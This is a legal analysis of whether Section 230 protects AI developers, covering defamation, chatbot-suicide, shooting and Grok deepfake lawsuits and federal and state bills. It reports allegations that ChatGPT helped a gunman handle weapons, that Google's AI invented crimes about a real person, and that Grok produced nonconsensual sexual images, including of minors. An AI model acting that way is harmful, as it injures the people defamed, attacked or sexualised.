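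Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier taken a different position. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator reminded him that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, according to the transcript in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* says that he "appeared to distance" AI companies from broad reliance on the law in an exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham that day. Plaintiffs can quote those remarks, but a chief executive's opinion does not change what a statute means and probably does not stop his company from using it as a defense.

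In other cases, developers have relied on different defenses. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation over false statements by ChatGPT. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation law in May 2025, without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious.

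Google tried a similar defence in a Delaware case brought by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He alleged that Google's AI tools had produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault, stalking and other crimes, citing invented sources, and had continued to do so after he complained. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists three arguments in Google's motion to dismiss: that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to a third party, or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Section 230 was not among them. Google also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026, allowing the case to proceed under Delaware's lenient test, which requires only that success be reasonably conceivable.

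In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself in February 2024, blamed the companion chatbot service Character.AI for his death. Futurism reported that Character Technologies, which runs the service, moved to dismiss mainly on First Amendment grounds and cited failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on those grounds, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

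Lawyers have offered explanations for this restraint, but these are interpretations, not the companies' own accounts. Boies Schiller Flexner suggests that AI companies recognize the limits of Section 230 and see the First Amendment as the more important defence. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the statute does not fit newly generated text. Its example is *Wolf River v. Google*, in which Google's AI Overview allegedly made claims about a company that were found nowhere else online, not even in the sources it cited. Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character Technologies, has co-written an article about Section 230. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes it as finding that courts are more reluctant to apply the law to AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

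A company that calls a chatbot's answer its own protected speech also undermines its Section 230 claim that someone else provided the answer. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on "the public's right to receive protected speech", in Blavin's words as quoted by Courthouse News. That argument does not require the company to be the speaker. A defendant that leaves Section 230 out of an early motion can generally still plead it in its answer to the complaint.

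### The Florida State University shooting

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is closer to the misuse that most worries legislators. According to the complaint, Phoenix Ikner, a student, shot and killed two people and seriously wounded five others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, who worked for the university's food supplier. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court in Florida on 10 May 2026.

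She alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT over several months while planning the attack. The chatbot identified guns and ammunition from photographs he uploaded and explained how to use the weapons. He allegedly consulted it again from his car minutes before he started shooting. Joshi accuses OpenAI of designing a product that gave him this help. She also says it should have recognized the danger and alerted a human who could have called the police.

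Joshi's lawyers expected a Section 230 defence and answered it in advance. They argue that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with users rather than passively storing other people's information, and that OpenAI created and developed the information used to train it. The second argument is weaker than it needs to be, because people outside OpenAI wrote much of the text that a language model learns from. Joshi would do better to argue that OpenAI helped create the answers Ikner received, whoever wrote the training text.

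OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI also appears to have raised a free speech defense, because Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Joshi's response to one. Neither summary mentions Section 230, so it is unclear whether the motion also relies on it. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026. Other survivors have also sued. *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) was filed in July, and *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley sued in August.

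Even if Section 230 does not apply, Joshi has the difficult task of showing that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime unless there is a special relationship between them. In *Bouck*, Seeborg did not require such a relationship for the negligence claim, because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its services. The allegation that defeats Section 230, that the company's product actively contributed to the harm, may therefore also help establish a duty. It supports Joshi's complaint about the chatbot's answers better than her complaint that nobody raised the alarm.

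Section 230 could also matter to the claim that OpenAI failed to raise the alarm, because that claim depends partly on what Ikner, rather than OpenAI, typed. In *Suddeth*, Seeborg held that the law barred claims that Meta had failed to warn users about known scams. But Meta had published the scammers' advertisements. OpenAI did not publish Ikner's messages to anyone, so it is hard to see how a duty to report them would treat OpenAI as their publisher.

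Causation is also a problem for Joshi. Ikner decided to shoot, and OpenAI can argue that he could have learned to handle the guns from a manual or a video. Joshi says Ikner's shotgun failed to fire and he used a Glock handgun. She will need evidence that ChatGPT's help, which allegedly covered both weapons, made the attack more likely or more deadly. The First Amendment is another issue, and Conway's refusal to dismiss *Garcia* helps Joshi there but does not bind the judge in her case.

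### Sexual images made with Grok

The lawsuits over Grok concern a different kind of misuse, in which the output itself does the harm. X users could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to edit the picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. Plaintiffs say many people typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes". *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a proposed class action filed in California on 23 January, accuses xAI of humiliating and sexually exploiting women and girls through the images. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the complaint also alleges that xAI, unlike its competitors, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data.

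KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes four plaintiffs. Three are X users who found that Grok had altered their photographs and posted the results in early January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to turn images of her as a minor into sexual ones, which nobody shared on X.

Her claim separates making an image from hosting it. X has a familiar Section 230 defence when a user uploads an image made elsewhere and the victim sues X for displaying it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported a February ruling that protected X in a suit over pornography posted by its users. The fourth plaintiff's complaint cannot be about hosting, because there was no post. For the other three, Grok both made the image and posted it, so xAI would have to show that the user provided the image, even though the user did not have it until Grok produced it.

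xAI does have an argument that Meta lacked in *Bouck*. Meta's tool allegedly added false statements that the scammers had not requested. A user who types "Remove her clothes" has asked for exactly the feature that makes the image unlawful. xAI could say that the user alone supplied the illegality and that Grok carried out the instruction. Against this, the user supplied only an idea and a photograph of a clothed person, while the nude body came from the model. Under the words "in whole or in part", the plaintiffs seem to have the better of this, but no court has decided it in the Grok cases.

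So far the company has fought mainly over where and when the cases will proceed. It has asked Pitts, who is hearing the California class action, to move the case to Texas under X's terms of service and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. KQED's account of these motions mentions no Section 230 defence. Pitts has refused to reverse an order allowing the plaintiffs to use pseudonyms. In New York, another judge declined to delay the transfer of a similar suit to Texas, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July. Transfer could affect the Section 230 issue because a Texas court would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and because the California case would leave Pitts, who decided *Forrest* according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

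Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March over sexual images of minors. The case could test the boundaries of Section 230, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. A later proposed class action alleges that xAI reuses abusive output as training material, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company had sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of generating child sexual abuse material.

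If Section 230 does not bar the plaintiffs' claims, they should find causation easier to prove than Joshi will. The images could injure the people shown without anyone acting on them, and Grok itself published many of them. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that xAI owed them a duty to prevent such images and that its safeguards were inadequate.

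## Attempts to settle the question by legislation

Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers AI output by amending the statute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to do so in June 2023 with S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill never became law, and no later federal law appears to have answered the question.

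### What S. 1993 would have done

The bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would add an exception to Section 230 for civil claims and criminal charges, under federal or state law, against the provider of an interactive computer service. The exception would apply if the conduct behind the claim or charge "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service.

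The bill would have let state prosecutors charge a developer over a model's output, even if Section 230 otherwise covers that output. Plaintiffs would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong. The bill also kept Section 230's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. Its exception covered only providers, so a person who forwarded someone else's AI-written post would have kept that section's immunity.

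The bill defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person supplies. Because the definition is based on what a system can do, it would cover a model that only corrected a comma in the disputed post.

A company provides generative AI when it offers the public a chatbot, and uses it when it runs a model itself, as a search engine does to summarize web pages. A forum does neither when a user pastes in a post written with another company's chatbot, so it would have kept its protection. The broadest word in the exception is "involves", because it would have removed protection even if the AI had contributed nothing to what makes the content unlawful.

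### A forum with a writing tool

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, attacked the definition's breadth in *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. He wrote that companies were building AI into almost everything, so the definition would cover much of the internet within a few years. He asked whether a social media site would lose its protection just for helping users write better posts.

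Suppose a gardening forum offers an AI tool that tidies up members' drafts. A member types a false accusation that a local nursery knowingly sells diseased trees, the tool fixes the spelling, and the nursery sues the forum. Today the forum probably keeps its protection, because the member supplied the accusation. Under S. 1993 the forum could lose it, because the nursery could argue that the forum had published a post involving AI that the forum provided, and that argument fits the bill's wording. If the tool had instead added a false statement that the nursery had been fined for selling diseased trees, the forum might lose its protection even without the bill, on the reasoning in *Bouck*.

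If the member ignores the button and writes the post alone, the forum should keep its protection, because publishing that post involved no AI. Masnick's criticism is too broad on this point. The bill removes protection from particular claims, so a company doesn't lose all its protection by adding an AI feature.

But the forum might also use a language model to screen every post for abuse. The nursery could then argue that the decision to leave the post up involved generative AI, even if the member wrote every word. The forum would still have protection for posts it removed in good faith, but perhaps not for those it left up, so it would be legally safer without the screening model. The Prodigy ruling created much the same problem for services that moderated their boards. The drafters could have avoided most of this problem by limiting the exception to cases where the AI supplied the unlawful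 part.

### Cruz's objection and Hawley's answer

In December 2023, Hawley prepared to ask the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. TechFreedom organized a letter opposing the bill. According to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), the signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the EFF and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They wrote that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation".

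Hawley made his request on 13 December, and Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. The exchange appears in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), the Senate's main business that day. Cruz complained that the committee had neither heard testimony on the bill nor debated it. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted to use liability against specific harmful behaviour. He said that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, and that he did not want trial lawyers suing every technology company over AI.

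In his opening speech, before Cruz objected, Hawley said that the bill contained no regulation and no new standards. He also said that he had asked the companies testifying before the Judiciary Committee that year whether Section 230 covered their AI, and that all of them had said no. After the objection, he said that he did not want to make technology companies more liable than other American companies. He said that parents should be able to try their case in court, and that "they may win; they may not".

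This is a fair reply to the charge that the bill singled out AI companies for punishment. It does not address services like the gardening forum, which Hawley did not discuss in the exchange. He also told the Senate that parents could do nothing in court about a chatbot that had recommended suicide to their child. He cited no ruling to support this, and the mother in *Garcia* later defeated a motion to dismiss.

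### Clarifying the law or changing it

The sponsors described their bill in two incompatible ways. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), a release from Senator Hawley's office, said the bill "would clarify" that Section 230 immunity does not apply to claims based on generative AI. The same release also said the bill "strips immunity from AI companies", and the bill's official title refers to waiving immunity. Both phrases imply that the immunity already exists. In 2024, another release from his office, *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*, referred to a government deal that "currently shields" AI companies.

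Whether the bill would clarify the law or change it matters to anyone suing now. If it would only clarify the law, Section 230 has never covered a model's output, and a victim can sue over something a chatbot wrote years ago. If it would change the law, developers are protected until Congress acts, and even then courts usually presume that such a change applies only to later conduct.

Masnick preferred the second reading. He asked why the senators would need to write the bill if Section 230 did not apply to AI companies. But legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that the sponsors wanted to clarify the law and that the bill strengthened the argument that Section 230 does not protect AI companies.

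S. 1993 would probably have confirmed current law in some cases and changed it in others. It would have confirmed most commentators' view that Section 230 does not protect the developer of a chatbot that invents a fraud conviction, but it would also have removed the protection that a forum probably has when its AI tool corrects the spelling in a user's post. A judge can learn little about current law from the bill's failure, because Senator Cruz objected to its breadth and the lack of committee work without saying what Section 230 already covered.

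### The dispute over a shield for AI

The Senate Commerce Committee returned to the subject on 18 March 2026, at a hearing for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against immunity for AI developers. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) said that a developer is responsible "in significant measure" for its model's output because it selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the conditions in which it runs. He thought the statute's text already excluded that output from protection, but urged Congress to say so before a court decided otherwise. He gave the example of *Zeran*, which he described as an understandable ruling whose broad reading of Section 230 shaped the law for decades.

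Carson accepted that Section 230 might still protect a platform that merely hosts posts its users made with AI. But the bill he recommended could remove even that protection whenever the platform had provided the AI tool. He called it legislation by Hawley and Senator Durbin, but a footnote in the republished testimony, *Learning From Section 230*, identifies it as S. 1993.

Carson also objected more broadly to shielding a young industry. Congress passed Section 230 before Google existed, and the law became very hard to amend once the companies it protected had grown powerful. He wanted developers' responsibility to increase with what their systems can do. His suggestions included independent safety audits and compulsory liability insurance priced by a system's capability and risk.

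The free-market R Street Institute warned in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that removing protection through S. 1993 "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". Masnick argued that Section 230 lets a company end a weak lawsuit with a fairly simple motion to dismiss. Without it, the company may have to gather evidence about what it knew, even if it is sure to win. Like Perault, he worried more about start-ups than about Google. He also feared that developers would stop their models from writing fiction, because nobody can train a model never to produce a false statement about a real person.

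The radio host's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the point about legal costs. It was already under way when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and OpenAI did not win until May 2025. A small developer might have settled or closed. But if Section 230 covered all output, the woman whose conviction a model invented would lose her strong claim against the developer along with plaintiffs whose claims were weak. The worry about start-ups and lawful speech is therefore a better argument for a limited immunity, such as the temporary one Perault proposed, than for stretching Section 230 to cover everything a model writes.

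### Federal proposals in 2026

S. 1993 expired with that Congress in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*. No one appears to have reintroduced the bill by early December 2026.

A March discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would go further than S. 1993. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), it includes a proposal by Senator Lindsey Graham to end Section 230's liability protections two years after enactment. Whether the protections cover AI output would then no longer matter, because everyone would lose them, including sites that only host what people write. The draft would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. As described, that duty would not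 help most victims of misuse, since someone cheated by a fraudster or shot by a gunman may not be a user of the chatbot.

Full repeal looks unlikely for now. Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation* reported that senators of both parties seemed hesitant about it at the March hearing. But CQ-Roll Call (2026) reported that Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse endorsed repeal during a committee debate in April.

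That debate was about Hawley's newer bill, the GUARD Act, which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 30 April. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, says the bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. Because Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, prosecutors could enforce those penalties regardless of who counts as the provider of the chatbot's words. But injured people could not rely on that exception in a civil suit.

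Other proposals concern liability more generally. In September, Cruz, Klobuchar and Senate majority leader John Thune were negotiating a duty for developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but the senators had not published it. A House Democrat later proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

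### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026, two days after the Commerce Committee's hearing, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which does not mention Section 230, recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

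Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology observes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (2026) that the White House's rule would avoid the dispute over AI output, because nobody would need to ask whether Section 230 protects a developer if a new federal rule already did. The two protections would cover different cases, though. Section 230 depends on who provided the content, while the White House's rule depends on who broke the law. In a case like *Joshi*, the rule might protect OpenAI even for answers that ChatGPT wrote, because the gunman committed the crime. It would not help a developer whose chatbot invented a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question, because no third party had acted unlawfully.

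In misuse cases, the White House's rule could therefore protect developers more than Section 230 does, but how much more depends on the exceptions. The framework would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against developers, including fraud and consumer protection laws. A widow suing a developer over a shooting would rely on negligence law, which is also generally applicable. The framework leaves unclear whether awarding her damages would "penalize" the developer for the gunman's crime.

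Tran sees a similar difficulty for state safety laws. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis, and she expects such a specific design rule to survive. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did. States might therefore avoid writing broader duties. The framework is currently only a recommendation, so it does not override any law.

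### Florida's proposal and the limit on state law

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants the kind of law that the White House opposes. On 8 September 2026 he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. Any business that owns, controls or distributes the system could be liable, including one with practical control over its design, training or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the possible penalties as fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state.

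Uthmeier's office was already investigating OpenAI, and in April it had widened the investigation to include the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Nobody had yet drafted the legislation, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove that a company knew of the danger. Legislators will not consider it before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session, according to WUWF (2026).

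If Section 230 covers a model's output, it would block much of this plan, because it overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. Florida could not convict a company, or let victims sue it for damages, merely because its chatbot told a user which ammunition to buy, since either would treat the company as the publisher of somebody else's information. The state would have more room to impose duties that do not depend on what the chatbot wrote, such as checking users' ages or reporting threats that users type.

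Section 230 would not stop the prosecution if the developer is at least partly responsible for creating the answer. The developer could still raise a First Amendment defense or argue that it lacked criminal intent. Congress could also block the Florida law by adopting the White House's recommendation, because the law would penalize developers for their users' crimes.
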